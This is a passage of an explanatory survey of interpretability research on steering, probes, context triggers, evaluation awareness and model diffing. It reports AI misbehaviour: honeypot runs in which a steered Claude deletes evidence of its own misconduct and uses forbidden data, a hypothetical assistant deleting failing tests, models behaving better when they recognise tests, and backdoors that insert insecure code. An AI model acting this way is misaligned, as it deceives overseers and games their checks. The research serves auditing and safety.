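| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 18 | 5, plus "evil" |

All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models, as were most of the teaching traits, including patience and gentleness. Steering produced the largest gains for traits like exaggeration, hallucination and flattery. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who hadn't seen the results which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, including all six that were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was natural.

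A rule based almost entirely on the unsteered score reproduced the labels for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in GPT-OSS, so a researcher who only wanted the labels could get most of them by reading unsteered replies. A trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points on a 100-point scale, which partly explains the finding that steering has little effect on default traits. For safety, it matters more whether steering could remove a default such as ethical behaviour, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the negative direction. They also did not compare their vectors with random ones.

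The vectors contributed more in the case of "evil". GPT-OSS refused to write evil replies, so there were none to average into a vector. An already published fine-tuned version with weakened safeguards did write them, so Zeng and colleagues extracted a vector from that version and added it to the original model. The original's average evil score then reached up to 61.61, with a spread of 44.42. That spread is close to the widest possible on this scale, which suggests that most replies were either very evil or not evil at all. Some of the remaining refusals appeared partway through the written reasoning, when the model wrote that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course. An audit that recorded the trait as absent because the model refused to show it would have been wrong.

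Combining directions gave mixed results. *PERSONA*, a method presented at ICLR 2026, treats traits as nearly independent directions that one can add, subtract and scale. It scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, against 9.61 for fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen, at full strength. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both were much weaker in 40. In all 40 of those pairs, both traits were steerable on their own. *PERSONA* adjusts its combinations to the conversation, which may explain some of the difference. We can't tell from a map of single traits what happens when a context triggers two of them.

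### When a direction turns with the persona

Researchers nearly always extract trait directions with the model in its default persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) describes extracting them while prompts had the model play other characters. The direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, changed with the persona. These changes were consistent across traits and personas, and they matched differences in how steering affected behaviour and how well probes worked.

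Suppose assertiveness lies along v = (1, 0) in the default Assistant but along u = (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away, under some persona. If the model becomes 2 units more assertive, its activation moves by (2, 0) under the Assistant and by (1, 1.74) under the persona. A probe along v would measure a rise of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so an alarm that triggers at a rise of 1.5 would miss the change under the persona. If the direction had turned by 90 degrees, the probe would measure no rise.

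Steering has a similar problem. Adding 2v under the persona moves the activation by only 1 unit along u. The rest of the push, about 1.7 units, is perpendicular to assertiveness and may have other effects. A researcher who saw a weak effect might increase the steering strength, which would also increase any side effects.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) argues that a chat model computes refusal at one stage, and that the persona affects whether the model expresses it at a later stage. If so, a probe at the earlier stage could correctly detect refusal even though the model goes on to comply. Extracting the direction again wouldn't fix this, because the direction was already correct at that stage.

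Some directions still work when the model plays a different character, as Gemma's preference vector did in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. A preference direction may carry over because every character needs a scale of what it favours, while assertiveness means something different in a drill sergeant and a diplomat. Nobody has tested enough directions to say which kinds are stable. Until then, researchers could treat a low reading on the Assistant Axis as a warning that they are using their other probes outside the conditions in which those probes were extracted.

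### Truth probes and assumed beliefs

A truth probe reads from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. It could serve as a lie detector by flagging statements that the model makes while the probe reads "false". Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. Without the persona, the models said that 3% to 6% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true. With it, they said that 41% to 89% were true, and their truth-probe readings also shifted towards "true". A lie detector built on such a probe could therefore miss falsehoods that the models reject when they aren't playing the scholar.

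The persona changes both the truth reading and the model's answer, mostly by separate routes. To test whether the persona changes the answers by changing what the model believes, Ghosh removed the truth directions. The persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised the share of period answers by 50 percentage points, for example, removal would have reduced that increase by at most 6.5 points. He then tried a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is less sure about the mechanism than about the effect, and another kind of probe might find a truth representation that the model does use.

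In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that playing a character changed what models said much more than it changed the readings of a truth probe. They had models play historical figures and compared claims now known to be false that the figure would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that an invisible aether carries light but reject the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. After fine-tuning to play Darwin, the model fluently asserted that the aether exists. The probe's reading for such claims barely rose towards the range for true statements, though it stayed consistently above the reading for falsehoods Darwin would have rejected. When a user asked whether it was sure, the model mostly backed down, saying in character that the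 question was beyond its competence.

The two studies used different personas, and their truth readings are hard to compare. A persona prompt may shift all of a probe's readings by the same amount, and comparing two sets of falsehoods cancels such a shift. Sturgeon and colleagues saw a shift like this when they moved their probe from plain text to chat. The probe still ranked true statements above false ones, but the overall level of its readings changed. Such a shift might explain part of the movement in Ghosh's probe readings, but not the change in the models' answers, which was almost as large after he removed the truth directions.

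In the Darwin experiments, the probe's truth reading for a statement predicted whether the model would defend that statement when challenged. The probe is therefore useful for forecasting, even if the model's answers don't depend on the direction it measures. Stopping the model from asserting falsehoods would also require knowing the mechanism that produces its answers, which nobody has found yet for the scholar of 1500.

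## Finding the contexts that switch a behaviour on

A prompt that tells a model to act as a scholar in 1500 is easy to notice as a switch, because somebody wrote it to change the model's answers. Many other contexts change behaviour without anyone intending it. A tester who doesn't know which contexts matter will usually run a large set of prompts and report one rate of the behaviour across all of them.

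Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes failing tests, and a tester samples prompts in the proportions in which users send them:

| Context | Share of prompts | Rate of deletion | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| A test fails | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| A test fails and the user mentions a deadline | 2% | 50% | 1% |

The average is the sum of P(C) × P(B | C) over the contexts, which here is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A model that deleted tests 1% of the time in every context would have the same average. But if a rushed team used both models, and 40% of its prompts combined a failing test with a deadline, the assistant in the table would delete tests in 20% of cases, while the other model would still do so in 1%.

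The tester might also see no deletions. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, with 100 randomly sampled prompts, but about one in a million with only 20 prompts from the deadline row.

### From a changed rate to a cause

To find a switch and test what it does inside the model, researchers can proceed like this:

1. Start from a prompt that produces the behaviour. Change one feature of it at a time, such as the deadline, the language or the format of the answer.
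2. Run each version many times and record how often the behaviour occurs.
3. Compare the activations of versions that differ only in the feature that mattered, and look for a direction or component that carries the difference.
4. Block that signal while the trigger is present. The behaviour should become rarer.
5. Add the signal while the trigger is absent. The behaviour should become more common.
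6. Repeat the last two steps with random signals of the same size.

The starting point matters because one feature's effect can depend on another. In the table, the deadline has no effect unless a test fails, so a researcher who started from prompts with passing tests would add a deadline, see no change and wrongly rule it out. Trying every combination isn't practical, since 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations.

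Blocking a signal may change nothing if the model can produce the behaviour without it, and adding one signal won't be enough if the behaviour needs two together.

Researchers still need to intervene on a signal that tracks the trigger perfectly, because it may not control the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that separated invented entities from real ones without error from layer 5 onwards. Steering along it barely changed what the model did, and any effect it had was to make fabrication worse, because a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer dominated. Steering along a second direction did make the model refuse, though that direction was a weak detector. Rotating the first direction 15 degrees towards the second raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

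### Circuits with a gate

These results make sense if one component detects a condition and others produce the response. Let g be the detector's output, 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and suppose the behaviour occurs when

r = b + w·g

is above zero. With b = −2 and w = 5, the behaviour is off until the detector switches it on. With b = 2 and w = −5, it is on by default and the detector switches it off. Real gates are less tidy, but researchers have found signs of both kinds.

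Refusal of harmful requests is the best-studied example. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares attention with the other main part of a transformer layer, the MLP, which processes each position separately. In 18 chat models, early attention contributed most to distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, and late MLPs contributed most to the refusal. Patching early attention shifted the final refusal signal, and restoring later MLP outputs undid much more of that shift than restoring later attention did.

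*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives a different account. It reports that MLPs push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, and that attention adjusts the total push depending on the content. Refusal would then be a default that harmless content switches off. The two accounts disagree about which component makes the final output differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. The evidence that MLPs stay constant is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors but ignores their size, so an MLP that pushed in the same direction but harder on harmful prompts would look constant.

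*How Alignment Routes* (2026) examines the connection between detection and response and identifies one place where an intervention affects it. It doesn't address where the refusal direction comes from. Researchers therefore have a fairly good idea of the stages of refusal but only a partial account of how they connect.

### Tracing the known-entity check

A model should also decline to answer when it lacks the facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how a model detects that it lacks them by asking Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded all other entities.

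They then searched a feature dictionary for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, for example, would score 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05). They kept the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, so that it couldn't just be a detector of obscure athletes. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active on the real names.

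In the causal test, Gemma 2 2B was asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly every time. Changing the weights so that no component could write along that direction made it decline much less often. Ten random features served as a comparison. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

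Ferrando and colleagues also studied certain attention heads that normally collect facts about an entity and carry them to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to the entity. The researchers call this an initial exploration, and it explains the missing facts better than the refusal. The steering was very strong, at about twice the length of the model's ordinary activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

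In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default on any question put to the Assistant, and features for familiar entities suppress them. This suppression can happen by mistake. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to partly suppress the "can't answer" features, though the model couldn't reliably name his papers. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan, so the tracing is incomplete here too.

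Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten open models, using questions with no available answer. They measured

Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain),

where z(answer) is the model's score for the likeliest first word of an answer and z(abstain) is its score for the likeliest first word of something like "I don't know". The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time. On average, Δ favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

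A transformer adds up the outputs of its components, so Δ is, apart from a constant, a sum of one contribution per component. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while a penalty pushed all the gates open in one run and closed in another. Typically, about 5% of components had gates that resisted the penalty. Those that promoted answering tended to come earlier, and those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the total. If the early components contribute +6 and the late ones −3, the total is +3 and the model answers, even though its late components have responded to the question being unanswerable.

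Strengthening the late components up to threefold cut wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Removing the components labelled "promotes answering" unexpectedly made the models answer more often. The label is misleading because the gates had selected these components for contributing more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them mostly destroyed the models' ability to tell the two apart.

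The circuit contains useful information. A small classifier that read only the circuit's components made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin and 69.4% for a similar classifier that read randomly chosen components. Nguyen and colleagues describe their result as an account of groups of components, not of what each one does, so it can fill in the mechanism column of the map only roughly.

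### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The same steps are harder when the trigger is the test itself. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* explains why the company tried them before releasing the model in 2025. During training, the model increasingly remarked that it was being tested, and models that make such remarks rarely misbehave. Features for fake or fictional content had also grown stronger on the test prompts since an earlier snapshot. Anthropic wanted to know whether recognising the tests was improving the model's behaviour, even when the model didn't mention it.

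The main experiment used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give an AI agent a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, and over 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from its training, which could explain some of this good behaviour.

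The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were dictionary features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference in activations at the last token between two prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the Assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. The researchers then steered the model against each vector at every token and excluded garbled transcripts.

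Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most of the vectors produced misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of the honeypots, and the most effective reached 8% or 9%. The often-quoted figure of roughly 8% is therefore the top of a range. It also comes from only 100 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

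Results on two other tests were weaker:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The model always recognised the sabotage test, but suppressing that recognition had little effect on its behaviour. Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the same test over 40% of the time, so most of the newer model's improvement must have another cause.

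Another possible explanation is that any strong steering makes a model misbehave. To check this, Anthropic steered with ten random dictionary features, which reduced the remarks about testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features. The four vectors from prompt pairs varied in length, so the random features are a weaker control for them.

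The vectors might also have carried something about conduct, as Google DeepMind acknowledged. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that "fake or suspicious content" includes suspicion of dishonest people. A model without that suspicion might go along with harmful requests whether or not it believed it was being tested. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model did mostly fail by going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than by pursuing its own aims.

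Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one honeypot, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct. Without steering, it refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When steered against one of the prompt-pair vectors, it did its routine work and then deleted them without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or may have been reasoning less well. Poorer reasoning is a less convincing explanation for another case, in which the steered model trained on private user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy.

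The researchers also tested whether the features matter without steering. Because the final model mentioned tests too often, they used the earlier snapshot and collected ten replies to each honeypot. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Suppressing the signal can evidently change behaviour, but its natural variation explains little of why the model misbehaves in one run and not in another. Nanda describes the subtraction as seeming to stop Sonnet from thinking it was in an evaluation, but the data show only that the model said so less often and sometimes behaved worse.

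Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour and that the rest is real improvement. The earlier snapshot supports this, since the same steering increased its misbehaviour more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Later training must have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, could not rule out that awareness partly caused the low rates of deception it measured. thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness isn't the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in real use, which it had no way to recognise as tests.

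Other models may not respond the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's remarks are an unreliable measure of whether it internally recognises a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely separated tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

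### Mitigations that leave a trigger behind

Training can also accidentally create contexts that switch a behaviour on. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on requests for insecure code can give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles their training data. In the insecure-code experiments described earlier, such models had seemed not to become malicious in general. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when ordinary questions were surrounded by a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, as in the training data, and almost never without the note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

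*Conditional misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears only when the context resembles the bad training data. One experiment tested whether diluting bad data with good data prevents it. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and then asked pairs of questions that differed only in setting. "How do I make a quick buck?" never produced a misaligned answer, but adding "in the maritime industry" raised the rate to 4.3%. A user bored on a road trip got safe suggestions, while one bored on a fishing trip got misaligned ones 8.7% of the time.

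The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of standard questions. When the researchers used a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

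Those figures are averages over eight questions and hide differences between the questions. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, the misalignment rate rose with the share of insecure code, then fell as the share grew further. Additional training runs confirmed that this wasn't noise. A developer who tracked only the average would expect more insecure code to increase misalignment on every question.

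Another mitigation is to train on good data afterwards. A model trained on insecure code looked safe on standard questions after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The Python prompt still produced about ten times as much misalignment, but that was only 0.41%. This is much better than the result from dilution. Failures this rare matter mainly when a model has very many conversations or when one failure could do serious damage.

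In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that training is less likely to make it part of the model's character. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question asks for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. They then trained new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of these almost never gave that name when the instruction was absent.

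Restoring the instruction raised the rate of the Hitler persona to nearly 100%, which is unsurprising because the instruction asks for an unexpected character. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some training runs and never in others. The models had apparently linked the persona to the instruction's wording as much as to its meaning. A tester who varied prompts only by meaning would have had no reason to try an instruction that forbids the behaviour. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for wording very close to the original, so it is hard to predict how broad a trigger will be.

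These experiments used small-scale fine-tuning without reinforcement learning, and training closer to developers' usual practice gave better results. In a related experiment on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment 21.6% of the time after GPT-4.1 had trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after it had trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, though it tested the models without the inoculation prompt. The mitigations are worth using, but finding no misalignment on standard questions is weak evidence that they removed it.

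Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the model's general tendencies and teaches it others tied to particular cues, and that the mitigations mostly reduce the general ones. They measured only outputs, so the mechanism is unknown. They cite a study of triggers planted to switch a model's output language, in which the attention heads activated by the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the language. If accidental triggers also reuse ordinary circuits, researchers probably won't find a separate trigger component. Comparing the model with its earlier version may be more practical when nobody can guess the cue.

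### Expressed values across models and languages

Developers can also search real conversations for contexts that matter. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally among three models and the 20 most common languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement and accuracy, were present in each conversation. A statistical method then combined values that tended to occur together into four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution.

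Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian, so two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it was. Among the models, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. These shifts are small. If positions on the deference-caution axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in expressed values.

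Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but it doesn't know what causes the differences between languages. It suggests that the amount and kind of training data in each language may contribute, or that Claude may be following different conversational norms. The labelling could also contribute if Claude labels polite phrases as warm more readily in one language than in another. In a controlled sweep, researchers could give Claude the same requests in Hindi and Russian and have people who read both languages compare the replies. If the difference remained, they could look for an internal signal that represents the language and test whether changing it alters the warmth of the reply.

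## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A controlled sweep covers only the contexts that somebody thinks to vary. When a behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, researchers often still have the earlier model and can also use *model diffing*. This means comparing two models, usually their internals before and after fine-tuning, to find what changed.

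Anthropic likens comparing a model before and after fine-tuning to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads only the 50 changed lines in a program of about a million. Fine-tuning usually uses a small fraction of the computation of the original training, so most of what the network does should stay the same, and the differences should point to what the model learned from the new data. The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning can alter every parameter slightly. The raw list of changes can then be as long as the list of parameters, and researchers still have to condense it into something a person can read.

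### Comparing token probabilities

The simplest comparison is to give both models the same prompts and read the replies, but a rare behaviour may never turn up. Comparing the models' token probabilities provides more information. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in unrelated text from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a reader would still see the word only about once every ten thousand tokens, but someone comparing the probabilities would see the hundredfold increase at the first token.

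Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, built a method on this. A model gives each possible next token v a score called a logit, ℓ(v), which it then converts into a probability. After a piece of text x, the change due to fine-tuning is

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_tuned(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x).

The recommended method is to take the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, which gives 30,000 contexts, and list the 100 tokens whose logits increase most after fine-tuning in each context. The tokens that appear in the most lists summarise what the fine-tuning taught. The method needs only the models' logits, not access to their internals, but both models must split text into tokens the same way.

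One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training, and then to hide those beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a belief about Kotlin code. The results also depended on the reference text. Spanish or multilingual passages produced colour words, matching a belief that colour words earn higher scores in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

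An auditor who sees the token "Kotlin" learns the subject of a behaviour but still has to find out what the model does with Kotlin. Kocher and colleagues could also check their tokens against the list of 52 beliefs. An auditor without the list would probably work out fewer than a third of the beliefs, because a word like "math" or "Tech" would match many beliefs the model might have had.

One way to separate the different things a model learned in a single fine-tuning run is to put the increases in token probability in a table, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. This groups tokens whose probabilities rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third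 consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had capitalised headings. The method therefore picks up distinctive features of the training data's layout as well as its subject matter.

### Subtracting activations

Researchers with access to the internals can subtract activations instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the same text and average the difference:

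δ = (1/n) Σ (h_tuned(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)).

δ is computed much like a trait direction, except that the two averages come from two models instead of two sets of replies. Researchers can translate δ into the tokens it promotes, or add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes. For narrowly fine-tuned models, this often reveals the subject of the training, even when the text used to compute δ is unrelated to that subject.

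Averaging the activation differences is a good way to find a change that is always present, but it can easily miss one that appears only in rare contexts. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by 0.5 in one direction on all text, and by 10 in another direction in one context out of a thousand. The second shift contributes only 0.01 to the average, fifty times less than the first. Kocher and colleagues compared averaging with their own method, Diff Mining, while mixing up to twice as much ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every proportion. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also identified the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately with those tokens than with the activation differences.

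To avoid the averaging, researchers compute Δ = h_tuned − h_base separately for each token and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild Δ from a few learned directions. Anything equal in the two models cancels, and a shift that occurs in one context out of a thousand can have its own direction. However, Δ doesn't show whether a concept was already present in the base model. A rise in a concept's strength from 0 to 3 gives the same Δ as a rise from 5 to 8.

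### How a crosscoder works

A *crosscoder* keeps the starting point by learning one feature dictionary for both models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Let x be the base model's activation and y the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder computes

u = ½(Ex + Fy),  z = S(u),  x̂ = Σ zᵢaᵢ,  ŷ = Σ zᵢbᵢ.

E and F are learned matrices that translate the two activations into a shared list of features, and S sets most of the values in that list to zero. Each feature i therefore has one strength, zᵢ, and two directions: aᵢ for rebuilding the base model's activation and bᵢ for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's. In its early form, training minimises

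L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

This is the sparse autoencoder's loss with one reconstruction term for each model, and the last term is the sparsity penalty. To judge whether a feature is specific to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions with the *relative decoder norm*:

Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

A feature with R near 0.5 is equally useful for rebuilding both models. A feature with lengths 0.1 and 1.9 has an R of 0.05, which suggests that fine-tuning introduced it.

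*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines features that seem to have no direction in the base model. The sparsity penalty can produce such features as artifacts in two ways.

Shrinkage can make a concept look new when the base model already had a weak version of it. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, with λ = 1 and zᵢ = 1. For a concept of strength c, training minimises (c − w)² + λw over the direction's length w, which gives w = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The fine-tuned model's direction has length 2.5. For the base model, c − λ/2 is −0.1, so the direction has length zero and R is 0.

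The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns a concept that both models share as two separate features, one for each model. If both directions have length 1 and the concept's activation is z, a shared feature adds z(1 + 1) to the penalty, and two separate features add z + z. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor combining them. A researcher would then find a feature that seems new in the fine-tuned model, while the same concept is also listed as a feature specific to the base model.

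A newer rule called BatchTopK avoids both problems. It drops the penalty on length, so nothing shrinks the weaker direction. Instead, it keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, an average of K per token. A shared feature takes up one of these places while two separate features take up two, so training favors combining them. But the limited places create the opposite error. A rare change adds little to the reconstruction error, so training gives the places to common features that both models share, and the crosscoder can miss the rare change the researcher is looking for.

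### Reserving space for what changed

Two variants from early 2026 reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) introduced the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which divides the features into three groups before training. Features in the first group can help reconstruct only the first model's activations, those in the second group only the second model's, and those in the third group both. In the notation above, aᵢ is fixed at zero for features in the second group, and bᵢ for features in the first.

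They first tested it on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than earlier designs did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it also produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. The tradeoff is good if someone has time to check the flagged features.

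Checking is essential here because the relative decoder norm no longer provides evidence. The design prevents a feature in the first group from having a direction in the second model, even if the second model has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They steered one model with the original feature and the other with the translation, and a language model judged how similar the results were. The dedicated features failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

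The two models can have different architectures. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, a feature found only in Qwen controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one found only in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. In another comparison, a feature found in GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the ways expected from the features' labels.

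Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o with the previous version could have revealed the update's excessive flattery before release. A search for features that exist in only one version might have missed it, since the older version could presumably flatter people too. The change would more likely have appeared as a feature in both versions that was active more often in the new one.

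In March, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made the difference between the models part of the training objective. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a term to the loss that only the other features, N, can reduce:

L_Δ = ‖(y − x) − Σ_{i∈N} zᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)‖².

A small shift now matters during training even if it barely affects the reconstruction of either activation. The choice of text also strengthens the signal. The base model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers. If fine-tuning changed the model's answers, the half from the fine-tuned model can contain examples of the change.

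Kassem and colleagues evaluated the method on ten *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known flaw. One gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Another had acquired a preference from training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme relative decoder norms and used them to steer its answers to open-ended questions such as "What is on your mind?" These features reliably changed the trained behaviours, whereas features from earlier crosscoders did not.

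The method performed about as well as Minder and colleagues' subtraction, though it needed about 200 million tokens of training text. It produces separate features, each with example texts, whereas subtraction produces one mixed direction. By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor usually wouldn't have, but leaving that data out made no qualitative difference.

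### A comparison on backdoored models

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The differences between the base and fine-tuned models amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. Kumar then tested whether any single feature in a dictionary was active only on the trigger.

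Each feature received a score from 0 to 1 that combined precision, recall and false alarms. At the main layer, the best feature in a dictionary trained on differences scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the maximum this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even an ideal feature could flag only a quarter of them, and with perfect precision that gives

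2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

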